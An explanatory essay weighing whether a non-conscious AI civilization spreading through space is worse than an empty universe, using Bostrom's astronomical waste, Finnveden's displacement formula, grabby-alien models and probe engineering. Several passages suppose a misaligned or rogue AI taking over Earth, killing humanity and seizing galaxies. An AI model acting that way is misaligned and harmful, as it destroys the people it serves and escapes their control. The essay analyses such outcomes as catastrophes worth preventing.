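# Would a non-conscious AI civilization that spreads through space be worse than an empty universe?

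## The question and what an empty universe means

AI systems might one day outlast humanity and settle other stars and galaxies. They could then form a civilization with science, industry and enormous wealth in which no member ever felt anything. Philosophers and AI researchers who think about the very long-term future disagree about how bad that would be. One common view is that it would be no better or worse than an empty universe, since in both cases nobody is there to enjoy anything or to suffer. Another view is that it would be worse, because the machines would use up matter, energy and territory that conscious beings from elsewhere, or from later in cosmic history, would otherwise have used.

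We can compare the two views by imagining three possible futures for one region of space, such as a few hundred galaxies around our own. In the first, descendants of humanity, biological or digital, settle the region and live well there. In the second, a non-conscious civilization settles it, meaning a technological society, here of AI systems, in which nobody has any conscious experience. In the third, no civilization from Earth ever reaches it, perhaps because a pandemic kills everyone before anyone can build a starship. People who value good conscious lives can easily favor the first future, so the dispute is about how to rank the other two.

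### A society with nobody in it

A being is conscious, as the word is used here, if there is something it is like to be that being, for example if pain hurts it or music sounds like something to it. Intelligence is a separate property, at least in principle. A textbook stores a lot of information, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Something that acts is a harder case, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has a thought experiment about it. Soares imagines a machine that performs random actions, checks whether a chosen result has come about, and resets time to try again if it has not. To an observer, the machine would seem to plan, scheme and get around every obstacle, though it does no thinking. Nobody can build such a machine, but the example shows that the ability to steer the world does not logically require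 experience. It does not show whether real AI systems will be conscious.

The standard picture of a society without experience comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how one could arise without anybody wanting it. Suppose people can copy human minds into computers, and the copies compete for work. A copy that rents an arithmetic module does its accounts more cheaply than one that does its own sums. The same soon becomes true of language, and eventually of decisions about how to run one's life. Copies that keep all their faculties lose out to the rest. What remains could be a booming economy of specialised modules, cleverer and more intricate than anything on Earth today, with no one in it whose welfare counts. Bostrom called this "an uninhabited society", but it is better known as "a Disneyland with no children", the name he gave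 it ten years later in his book *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom thinks a mind running on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons, provided it was conscious. He compares non-conscious AIs to companies and states, which are highly complex but which people dissolve without guilt once they serve nobody, because a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel. If an economy consisted only of such entities, nobody would benefit from the wealth it produced.

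If Bostrom is right, a non-conscious civilization has no value in itself, good or bad. This holds only if "non-conscious" is defined strictly, so that it applies to everything the civilization ever makes. AI systems that felt nothing themselves but filled galaxies with happy minds would not count as a non-conscious civilization.

Even so, one can reject the premise in two ways. Soares finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, prefer a universe of evolved aliens with a strange culture and a long history to an empty one, even if none of the aliens felt anything. Anyone who applied the same reasoning to AI systems would give the non-conscious civilization some value, and might then rank it above an open universe. Brian Tomasik, an essayist concerned above all with reducing suffering, gives reasons to rank it lower. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik considers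 the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik argues that such an AI would still have reason to do science, which might involve experiments on sentient creatures, and would need a huge workforce of intelligent robots that might themselves be able to suffer. If that is right, the supposedly non-conscious civilization contains victims and could be worse than an empty universe for reasons unrelated to aliens.

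### Two meanings of "empty"

Once the non-conscious civilization is assigned a value of zero, the answer depends on which of two things "an empty universe" means.

An empty universe can mean one that is permanently empty, in which no conscious life ever uses the resources in question, whatever Earth's successors do. No aliens live near enough to come, none evolve later, and no surviving species on Earth ever develops space travel. Preemption, which means taking resources first so that others who would have used them cannot, gives no reason to rank the non-conscious civilization below this kind of empty universe, because there is nobody to preempt. For someone who values only conscious life, stars that power machines that feel nothing are no better or worse than stars that burn out unused.

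An empty universe can also mean one that agents from Earth never settle, which leaves it open for other life to use later. Suppose conscious beings would have arrived in 500 million years and lived well there for billions more. A non-conscious civilization that already holds the territory would prevent that good, even if nothing bad happens inside its borders. It would do no harm of this kind if nobody else would ever have arrived.

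A civilization of humanity's conscious descendants would take the same territory and shut out the same latecomers, but its supporters can weigh the conscious lives it would put there against that loss. The non-conscious civilization offers nothing to weigh against it.

The scale of the possible loss depends on both engineering and cosmology. The engineering is the self-replicating probe, a machine that travels to a new star or galaxy and builds copies of itself from the material it finds there. The copies then travel to new targets and do the same, so the home planet has to launch only the first few probes. This is why people take seriously the idea that a single planet could give rise to a civilization spanning many galaxies.

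Cosmic expansion limits how far a civilization from Earth can spread. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that probes leaving Earth now could ever reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so beyond a certain distance even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would never arrive. Aliens have their own reachable regions, centred on their homes. A civilization from Earth can preempt them only where the regions overlap, though it can also preempt life that has yet to evolve in the territory it takes.

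### Where the argument comes from

The idea that aliens might settle space in humanity's place first came up in a different debate, about whether human expansion would be good. Tomasik worked through the case with made-up numbers, counting only suffering, so every outcome scores zero or less. He supposed that settlement by humans would cause half a unit of suffering, and settlement by aliens, who may be less compassionate, a full unit. Humans should then go first only if the chance of aliens arriving later is above one half. But the expansion might stop being guided by humane values. If, as he also supposed, the chance of that is one half and the result is no better than alien settlement, the chance of aliens arriving has to be above three quarters.

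In a variation closer to the case of the non-conscious civilization, control is lost to a rogue AI that causes no suffering. Such an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, and they cannot stop it. If aliens lose control to such AIs as often as humans do, the required chance of aliens falls back to one half. On Tomasik's terms, the harmless AI alone scores zero, while a universe left open to aliens who suffer scores less than zero, so the non-conscious civilization is better than the open universe. Preemption therefore counts against the civilization only if the aliens it shuts out would have had lives worth living, and anyone who argues from preemption has to explain why they would.

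In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider who might settle space if humanity died out. They name aliens, an AI that humanity had built and failed to control, and other animals on Earth, which have hundreds of millions of years left to evolve a civilization. The first part of their article assumes that the universe stays empty without humanity, and the second part drops that assumption. They illustrate the difference with two invented readers. Ana thinks human expansion would do more harm than good, but she should expect even worse from other settlers who share fewer of her values, so dropping the assumption gives her more reason to want humanity to survive. Chris is optimistic about human expansion, but if other settlers would do reasonably well, he should think human extinction somewhat less terrible than he did. Brauner and Grosse-Holz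 expect that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers wanted, would colonize space, and they hold that colonization guided by human values would be better on nearly every moral view.

That comparison is between the AI and humanity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, a contributor who writes as Evira compared the AI with aliens instead. In a question whose title begins *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, Evira asked whether some ways for humanity to die out are worse than others because of how they affect aliens, and gave a worked example.

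Suppose there is on average one advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, and that each can reach its own 100 and those of its neighbours. If a rogue AI takes over Earth, spreads through our 100 galaxies and turns them into something worthless, such as paperclips, it is unlikely to let anyone else put them to better use. If an engineered disease or a nanotechnology accident kills everyone instead, humanity is also gone, but a neighbouring civilization can still do something worthwhile with our galaxies. Evira concluded that people should put more effort into preventing catastrophes that stop other civilizations from using space, such as rogue AI, than into preventing those that don't.

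The conclusion rests mostly on assumptions built into the example. Evira acknowledged that the reasoning matters much less if civilizations are so sparse that none will ever come within range of another, which is the case of the permanently empty universe. The aliens must also use the galaxies for something valuable. Evira argued briefly that humans value fun and learning because those tastes helped their ancestors, and that similar evolutionary pressures might have produced similar tastes elsewhere. Evira said only that this "weakly suggests" an overlap, which seems about right.

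The replies mostly questioned the step from a rogue AI to a civilization that holds whole galaxies. One commenter pointed out that the AIs able to end human civilization may greatly outnumber those that would also conquer space, and that even an expanding AI might not spread far enough to stop anyone else. Another thought that many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens, since a disaster need not involve a single superintelligent agent with a plan for the cosmos. Even such an agent might meet a stronger rival, or trade with it. These are fair objections to Evira's ranking of real-world risks, but they are weaker against the narrower claim about a non-conscious civilization that does expand, because that claim assumes the expansion.

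Riché later modeled the comparison formally in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI…*, giving a well-aligned civilization from Earth the value 1 and a misaligned one the value 0. The outcome with no civilization from Earth has a positive value because aliens then use much of the same space. In this model, a misaligned AI is therefore a net loss even if it does nothing good or bad itself. On this basis, the opening post of the same series, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, proposes giving early AI systems an active wish not to colonize space and removing it later if they turn out to accept correction. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky hold a related view. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a superintelligence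 with no regard for other perspectives would probably be hungry for resources and would cut off any other civilization in its part of the universe.

### An empty shard as the zero point

A 2022 essay by Soares ranks possible futures on a scale that shows how easily such comparisons can leave out the loss to others. Rob Bensinger expanded the essay from a draft by Soares and conversations between the two, and came up with many of the scale's main divisions. Its seven grades run from a "strong utopia", which realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value, to a "strong dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. The zero point is an empty "universe-shard", the part of the universe that Earth could in principle reach before its probes ran into the limit set by cosmic expansion or the well-defended border of an advanced alien civilization. Anything worse than an empty shard is a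 dystopia. The non-conscious civilization belongs in the grade "Unconscious Meh", which covers futures that have little or no experience anywhere and are no worse than an empty shard. The essay's example is a shard tiled with tiny, pointless molecular squiggles.

Soares's grade does not count what aliens lose. Soares draws the edge of the shard where the alien border would be if Earth expanded. Space that the aliens already hold when the two sides meet lies outside the shard, so nobody from Earth gets credit or blame for it. Space that the aliens would have gone on to settle if nothing from Earth had stopped them lies inside. There Soares compares the squiggles with permanent emptiness, so the aliens' loss of that space cannot lower the grade.

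Soares also considers a random alien species taking over the whole shard, and guesses, with considerable doubt, that this would be far better than leaving it empty. If squiggles are about as good as emptiness and the aliens are much better, then squiggles that keep the aliens out are worse than leaving the universe open to them.

The size of the gap is less clear, because in Soares's scenario the aliens arrive tomorrow and get everything, whereas real aliens might arrive very late, take only part of the region or never come. Soares remarks in passing that if the nearest aliens were 500 million light-years away, human extinction would leave all the stellar fuel within that distance wasted. Most of that fuel would be wasted for the first few hundred million years, but what happened after that would depend on whether the aliens had set out.

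### The premises

The case for ranking a non-conscious civilization below a universe left open rests on five premises.

1. **The civilization has no value in itself.** If it had some, that could make up for what others lose. If it contained suffering, it could be worse even than a permanently empty universe.
2. **It expands through many galaxies and keeps what it takes.** One that stayed at home would leave nearly all of the region open.
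3. **Other life would otherwise have used some of that space.** If none would, the open universe is a permanently empty one under another name, and the two outcomes tie.
4. **Those others would be conscious, and their lives would on balance be good.** If they felt nothing, the tie returns. If their lives were mostly misery, keeping them out would be a benefit.
5. **It is a moral loss when such beings get less, or never come to exist.** Someone who denies this can accept the other four and still have no reason to rank the non-conscious civilization lower.

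## How the loss to others is counted

The usual way to quantify the loss from unused space comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper about delay. Bostrom points out that stars are burning now with nobody around to use their energy, and that an advanced civilization could use it to support people with lives worth living. Each year of delay therefore means losing the lives that the year's energy could have supported. This loss is called "astronomical waste".

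To estimate it, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and supposes that it contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization might get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives per second. (The exact division gives 3 × 10²⁸, but the inputs are far too rough for the difference to matter.)

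Some readers will doubt that simulated people are possible, so the paper repeats the calculation with biological humans. At ten billion people per star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives.

Someone who isn't a utilitarian can also accept this kind of sum. It works on any view that counts a good life equally no matter when it is lived or how many other people are living well, and Bostrom thinks even these conditions can be relaxed a little. Applying the sum to aliens also requires counting a good life equally no matter who lives it.

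Bostrom's practical conclusion is that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he thinks cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. An existential risk, as he uses the term, is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its potential.

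Both a pandemic that kills everyone and a takeover by non-conscious machines fit that definition. If nobody else would ever use the resources that humanity's descendants leave unused, the two catastrophes are also equally bad for the long-term future, since each loses everything. Bostrom mostly writes as if nobody else would use them. He does mention aliens in a footnote, where he says that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have colonized much of it before we could get there. The argument from preemption is instead about space that Earth's descendants would reach first and somebody else would have reached later.

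### Subtracting what others would have done

Lukas Finnveden, who studied how common spacefaring civilizations are likely to be, corrected the sum with a simple formula. The expected value of expansion from Earth is

**sp(v − qa)**

where

- s is the volume of space that a civilization from Earth would get;
- p is the probability that life from Earth survives long enough to get it;
- v is the value that the civilization creates per unit of space;
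- q is the displaced share, the fraction of that space that other civilizations would otherwise have settled;
- a is the value that those other civilizations would have created per unit of space.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that Earth's civilization would get 100 galaxies by expanding, and that aliens would eventually settle 64 of them if it stayed at home. The 100 galaxies produce 100v if Earth's civilization expands and 64a if it doesn't, because the other 36 stay empty. The difference is 100 × (v − 0.64a). Multiplying by p allows for the chance that the expansion never happens. The formula leaves out galaxies that aliens would hold in either case, because they don't affect the comparison.

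The formula therefore measures expansion against a universe left open, and a negative result means that leaving the space alone would have been better. Dropping qa turns the formula back into Bostrom's version, which measures expansion against a permanently empty universe.

For a non-conscious civilization, v is 0 and p becomes the chance that such a civilization arises and spreads. The expression is then −spqa. If p is positive, this is negative when q and a are both positive, zero when either is zero, and positive when q is positive and a is negative.

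### A worked ranking

Finnveden's main estimate of q is 0.64, from a simulation in which our existence counts as evidence that civilizations are fairly common. Suppose aliens would use space exactly as well as a good civilization from Earth, so that v and a are both 1. Per unit of space, a good Earth civilization then yields 1, a universe left open yields 0.64, and non-conscious expansion and a permanently empty universe both yield 0.

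We can express this loss in Bostrom's units of lives per century. If the 0.64 applied to the Virgo Supercluster, a non-conscious civilization there would deprive others of about 6 × 10³⁷ simulated lives per century in expectation, or 6 × 10²² biological ones, counting from when those others would have arrived. But the 0.64 is an average over all the space that Earth's civilization would get, and over many guesses about how crowded the universe is, so the true share in any particular supercluster might be 0 or 1.

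The formula assumes that value grows in proportion to space. Finnveden noted that this assumption fails for someone who cares more about a civilization's first thousand galaxies than about the next two thousand. On such a view, the loss to others could be much smaller than 0.64, because aliens who meet a non-conscious civilization still have their own territory. Suppose they already hold 1,000 galaxies and would have taken 100 more. They miss a 10% gain if value is proportional to space, about 5% if it grows with the square root of space, and practically nothing if it levels off completely after the first few galaxies. This reasoning doesn't apply to species that never evolve because another civilization took their planet first, since they have no other territory.

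### What it implies for priorities

Replacing a non-conscious takeover with a good future gains 1 unit of value per unit of space, because the takeover would have yielded nothing. Replacing a quiet extinction, such as one caused by a pandemic, with a good future gains only 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, because others would have used much of the space anyway. Averting the takeover is therefore about 2.8 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.36). If unused resources stayed unused, as Bostrom assumes, averting either catastrophe would be equally valuable.

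A commenter replying to Evira's question about aliens and extinction had already put the figure at about 3. The commenter used the rounded shares in Finnveden's summary, in which others would settle around 70% of the space and 30% would stay empty. Dividing 1 by 0.3 gives 3.3. As in the example above, the commenter assumed that aliens are as good as humans, that the AI's use of space is no better or worse than leaving it empty, and that whoever takes a galaxy first can hold it.

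The commenter noted that the ratio falls if aliens are worth less than humans or if the AI has some value, and rises if the AI does positive harm. If aliens are worth half as much as humans, averting extinction gains 0.68 and the ratio drops to about 1.5. If aliens would do as much harm as humans do good, averting extinction gains 1.64 because it also keeps the aliens out. Extinction is then the worse of the two catastrophes.

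The displaced share matters even more. Finnveden was willing to believe anything from about 0.3 to 0.95. If aliens are as good as us, the ratio is 1.4 with a share of 0.3 and 20 with a share of 0.95, so it would be a mistake to treat 2.8 as a measured quantity.

The ratio is also per catastrophe averted, so it doesn't show how to spend money. Preventing a pandemic might be far easier or far harder than preventing an AI takeover. The ratio also counts only the use of distant space, which leaves out the billions of people alive today, whom either catastrophe might kill.

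A less obvious weakness is that the 0.36 holds only if humanity does well after being saved from extinction. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of doing well and a 40% chance of losing everything to non-conscious machines. Then v averages 0.6, and 0.6 − 0.64 is −0.04, so saving humanity from the pandemic would do slightly more harm than good in distant space.

That result assumes that humans are fallible but aliens are not. If aliens also lose control of their machines 40% of the time, a is 0.6 as well, and averting extinction gains 0.6 − 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.22. This seems a fairer comparison unless there is reason to think aliens are more careful than we are. It also widens the gap between the two catastrophes, because replacing a takeover with a future that is certain to be good still gains 1, now more than four times as much.

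Riché's model also gives a misaligned AI a value of zero, and it applies this doubt to both Earth's civilization and alien ones. It values a universe that Earth leaves open at three quarters of what an expanding civilization from Earth would produce on average, failures included. In Riché's more optimistic scenario, about two thirds of the civilizations that Earth might send out are aligned. Making the civilization more likely to be aligned is then about seven times as valuable as reducing the risk of extinction from nuclear or biological weapons, compared with a little under two times when the model leaves out aliens. These figures also rest on the assumption that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to shift than those near one half.

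The same arithmetic gives a reason to work on takeovers even when there is no hope of a good future from Earth. In the original example, turning a non-conscious takeover into a quiet extinction gains 0.64, more than the 0.36 gained from turning a quiet extinction into a good future. This reasoning is behind Riché's suggestion of giving early AI systems a wish not to colonize space. The reasoning only works if q and a are both fairly high. If aliens are half as good as us, the two gains become 0.32 and 0.68, so the second is larger.

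### How good the machines would have to be

For someone who thinks a civilization without experience has some value, that civilization is as good as a universe left open if its value per unit of space equals qa, and better if its value is higher. In the worked example, the break-even point is 0.64. Someone who values an unfeeling society's science or culture would therefore have to rate that society at almost two thirds the value of a flourishing conscious one before preferring it to an open universe, which is a high rating for anyone who gives consciousness any special weight.

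We can also express the break-even point as a share of resources. To break even, a mostly non-conscious civilization would have to set aside 64% of its territory for conscious minds who lived as well as we would, assuming the rest was worth nothing.

The break-even value is much lower if aliens would make poor use of space. If their use would be worth a tenth of ours (a = 0.1), the break-even value is only 0.064. If a is −1, it is −0.64, so even a machine civilization containing a good deal of suffering could be better than a universe left open to aliens.

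### Allowing for late arrival

Stars burn down while nobody uses them, so a galaxy that aliens reach in five billion years would be less useful to them than it would have been when machines from Earth could first have arrived. We have left this loss out of the example so far. We can include it with one more factor, r, the fraction of the original value that is left when the aliens arrive. The formula becomes **sp(v − qra)**, and the break-even point becomes qra.

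The length of the wait is very uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, modeled the spread of alien civilizations in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and described two possible worlds in detail. In the world that best fits what we observe, the median wait before another expanding civilization becomes visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years. In the other, where a civilization from Earth would control a large share of the space it could reach, the median wait is 20 billion years. The aliens themselves would arrive later still, because probes travel more slowly than light.

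These waits are for Earth, but r depends on the gap, at each galaxy, between when Earth's machines would arrive and when somebody else would. The gap is almost the whole wait near Earth and shrinks to zero far away, close to where the two expansions would have met.

The effect of a delay depends on how long the star lasts. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a delay of 1.5 billion years uses up 30% of its remaining life, and a delay of 20 billion years outlasts it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun, a lifetime of 15 to 30 billion years. Red dwarfs are smaller and dimmer still and can last up to 20,000 billion years, so even the longer delay uses up very little of their lives.

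Riché guessed that the average loss is only about 6%. This assumes a 50% chance that most of the usable energy lies outside stars, in loose hydrogen and helium, dark matter or dark energy, where little of it decays. Riché assigned another 20% to cases where a new species on Earth builds a spacefaring civilization fairly soon, which would keep the wait short. For the remaining 30%, Riché assumed a loss of about a fifth, and 30% of a fifth is 6%.

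This looks too low. Nobody knows how to run anything on dark energy, and the figure of a fifth assumes that orange dwarfs last for around 100 billion years, several times longer than the Center on Long-Term Risk supposes. The point about loose gas is stronger. By Riché's figures, the universe has about seven times as much matter in loose gas as in stars, and a civilization able to cross between galaxies might well be able to burn it. Latecomers might also lose less than the burning of stars suggests, because the minimum energy a computation needs falls as the universe cools. If they wanted to run simulated minds, they might have planned to wait for a colder era anyway, though they would still need some fuel to be left by then.

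The table keeps q at 0.64 and a at 1 and varies only what the latecomers have left.

| Value left for latecomers (r) | Universe left open | Gain from averting a quiet extinction | Averting a takeover compared with averting extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.8 times as good |
| 94% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.5 times |

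Delay also reduces the number of galaxies that latecomers can ever reach, a loss that would be easy to count twice. According to the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a signal that leaves Earth now at the speed of light can reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting shrinks that radius by about one light-year and the volume by about one part in 5.5 billion. A civilization that set out from here 1.5 billion years from now would be unable to reach almost a quarter of the volume reachable today. Finnveden's simulation already includes this loss, so it is part of q, and r should cover only the condition of the galaxies when latecomers arrive.

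Late arrival can shrink the difference between non-conscious expansion and a universe left open, but it's hard to see how it could remove it entirely. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have permanently cut off neighbouring groups of galaxies from one another. Anyone arriving from another group has to do so before then, and many red dwarfs will still have trillions of years left to burn at that point.

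## How an expanding civilization takes resources from others

The argument's second premise, which the sums so far rely on, is that a non-conscious civilization would spread through many galaxies and keep what it took. If this is false, the machines would leave most of the universe open to others. No spacecraft has yet reached another star, so the evidence consists of calculations about what known physics allows.

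### Launching the probes

The most detailed estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that engineers will eventually manage anything that already happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so they think 30 grams is a reasonable weight for a self-copying machine, including its AI and its arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a self-copying machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on much more cautious assumptions.

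The launches need a great deal of energy, so the plan is to take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use the power to mine material and throw it into orbit, where other machines make it into collectors, which provide the power to mine more. If each batch takes five years to process, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud around the Sun that captures much of its light.

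Electromagnetic guns then fire probes straight at every galaxy within reach. The probes carry rockets only for braking at the other end.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
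| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times are calculated for a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's output, with half of that energy going into the probes' motion. With the 500-tonne machine instead of the 30-gram one, the longest time rises to 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journeys.

Armstrong and Sandberg regard intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets as the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that the longest journey would require launching 31 probes for one to survive, and round this up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with the dust's density, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to more than 700 trillion.

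Slower probes can survive collisions with larger grains. However, the calculation uses a probe cross-section of only one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe that thin would be about 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. The heavier probes would need shielding, which the calculation leaves out.

So relying on the six-hour figure would be unwise, but energy is still unlikely to be the obstacle. If the launches took a million times as much energy as estimated, the swarm could still collect it in about 700 years. It's much less certain that a small machine can travel through intergalactic space for billions of years and still work when it arrives.

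### How far the probes can get

Probes that work perfectly still cannot reach most galaxies, because space is expanding. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, writes the distance a probe can cover as

**R = ∫ v / a(t) dt**

with the integral running from the launch date into the infinite future. Here v is the probe's speed, and a(t) is the scale factor, which measures how far space has stretched by time t compared with today. Dividing by a(t) converts everything into today's distances. A light-year that a probe crosses after space has doubled in size counts as only half a light-year on today's map.

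The total is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up. In the long run, distances between galaxy groups will double about every 12 billion years. If they already doubled at that rate, a light ray would cover 8.7 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and half of that in the 12 billion after. The sum approaches a limit of 17.3 billion light-years. The true limit is slightly lower, 16.5 or 16.6 billion, because space is currently expanding a little faster than its long-run rate.

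The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, but Ord calculates that less than 5% of the galaxies in it are within reach, even at nearly the speed of light. The share falls with the cube of a civilization's speed, because the radius it can reach is proportional to its speed. At a tenth of light speed, a civilization could get only a thousandth of the matter available at nearly the speed of light.

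These figures assume the civilization keeps up its speed. A coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes, so the fission probes in the table get only about 4 billion light-years away, rather than the more than 8 billion (half of 16.5 billion) they would reach at constant speed. A civilization that stopped along the way to launch new probes could reach about eight times as many galaxies with the same rockets.

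A century's delay shrinks the reachable volume by only about one part in 55 million, or roughly 300 of the 20 billion galaxies Ord estimates are reachable. These estimates assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays roughly constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how far a civilization could reach, and civilizations that now seem too far apart to meet could end up competing for the same galaxies.

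### Taking a galaxy and dividing the space between

A replicator that reaches a new galaxy lands on an asteroid or planet, builds solar collectors from local material, and eventually launches probes to the galaxy's other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators would be enough to claim nearly every star within reach.

How much material latecomers would find there depends on how the machines get their energy. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as energy, according to Ord. A civilization that only collected starlight would leave most of the material for whoever came next. One that tried to get as much energy as possible would have a reason to drop the stars into black holes.

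The standard model of what happens when two civilizations meet comes from *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016). In this model, the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it, because self-copying machines can fill a galaxy in less time than it typically takes to travel between galaxies. If two civilizations set out at the same time and at the same speed, they meet on a plane halfway between their homes.

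If two civilizations expand at the same speed but one starts earlier, the older one already fills a sphere when the younger one sets out. Every point on the border between them is therefore farther from the older civilization's home than from the younger one's by the radius of that sphere. These points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilization.

Olson focuses on the case where humanity is the latecomer and spots an older civilization just as we are about to expand into space. For our question the roles are reversed, and aliens see the first signs of machines spreading from Earth. The table applies his formula to two civilizations that start 3 billion light-years apart.

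| Speed of both civilizations (share of light speed) | Share of its reachable space that the latecomer keeps |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

The latecomer does so badly at high speeds because the older civilization travels close behind its own light. At 99% of light speed, the frontier has covered 99% of the distance by the time anyone at the other end can see that the expansion has begun. Above about 75% of light speed, faster technology shrinks the latecomer's territory, because the older civilization gains more from the added speed. With two older neighbours, each 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in its sky, a latecomer that expands faster than about 76% of light speed runs into a border in every direction.

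These shares measure the loss as a fraction of what the latecomer would otherwise have taken. The displaced share q measures the same contested space as a fraction of what the older civilization takes, so it also depends on the number of rivals. The model assumes that the latecomer gets to launch, but life on a planet may never do so if the machines reach it too early.

### Whether machines that feel nothing would spread faster

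Non-conscious machines would take more than their share of resources if they could expand faster than civilizations that care about something besides growth. There is some reason to think they could. In Bostrom's story about uploaded minds, competition eliminates everything that doesn't help them compete, and a probe whose only purpose is to make more probes would not divert resources to anything else.

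Storing a civilization's goals would add almost no weight to a replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg put the storage density of DNA at about 10²¹ bits per gram. At that density, a gigabyte of instructions about what kind of society to build would weigh about a hundredth of a billionth of a gram. If this slowed a 30-gram replicator in proportion to the added weight, then over the distance to the edge of the reachable universe the replicator would fall less than two light-days behind one without the instructions.

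The instructions can also wait, because a civilization that wants happy lives can spread as fast as anyone else and start building homes only once no unclaimed galaxies are left. The reachable universe is too small for a tiny difference in speed to matter, though in an endless universe it would eventually decide the outcome.

A more serious worry is that the goals would change on the way. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that settlers who hop from star to star will evolve towards rapid expansion and leave nothing useful behind. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that such evolution needs many generations, while their plan has only two or three. Digital machines can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which living things can do only to a limited extent.

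So a conscious civilization could probably keep pace, though it would need enough self-control to leave its wealth unused for billions of years, and it would have to send machines ahead rather than living bodies. Debating for a million years before launching would make little difference, because a rival would gain at most a million light-years in a race over billions of light-years. It therefore seems fair to assume, as in the worked example, that a good civilization from Earth and a non-conscious one would take about the same territory from the same neighbours.

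### When the machines take less

The step from an AI catastrophe to a civilization that holds whole galaxies can fail in several places.

An AI might destroy humanity without being able to replace it, since killing everyone is easier than also keeping the power stations and chip factories running afterward. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes what a civilization needs before machines can expand on their own, including robots that repair themselves, factories that make critical components away from the home planet, and computers that run for centuries. He guesses that humanity will have these in 50 to 200 years. An AI that took over earlier would have to build whatever was missing itself. If it failed, space would be as open to others as if a pandemic had killed humanity. In the formula from the previous section, this lowers p, the chance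 that a non-conscious civilization arises and spreads.

Machines might also spread while using few resources. Ivliev imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1% of light speed, each carrying archives, scientific instruments or stored genomes. In 10,000 years, one launch a year would cover the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Even a billion would occupy only 0.4% of the Milky Way's stars, and each would use a small part of its system's resources. At 1% of light speed, the machines could reach very roughly 20,000 galaxies, in about a millionth of the volume reachable near light speed.

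For latecomers, this would be almost the same as an unclaimed universe. But Ivliev's civilizations are quiet because they want to preserve life and knowledge, avoid interfering with other biospheres, and keep their own replicators under control. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible would have none of these reasons to hold back.

Ivliev also discusses Sergey Popov's view that rational AI would see little point in settling the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. He answers that advanced civilizations won't all share the same values, so it's hard to believe that all of them would stay home. This is a good objection to using Popov's view to explain why we see no aliens, since a single exception would undermine the explanation. It is much less useful for judging whether one particular AI from Earth would expand.

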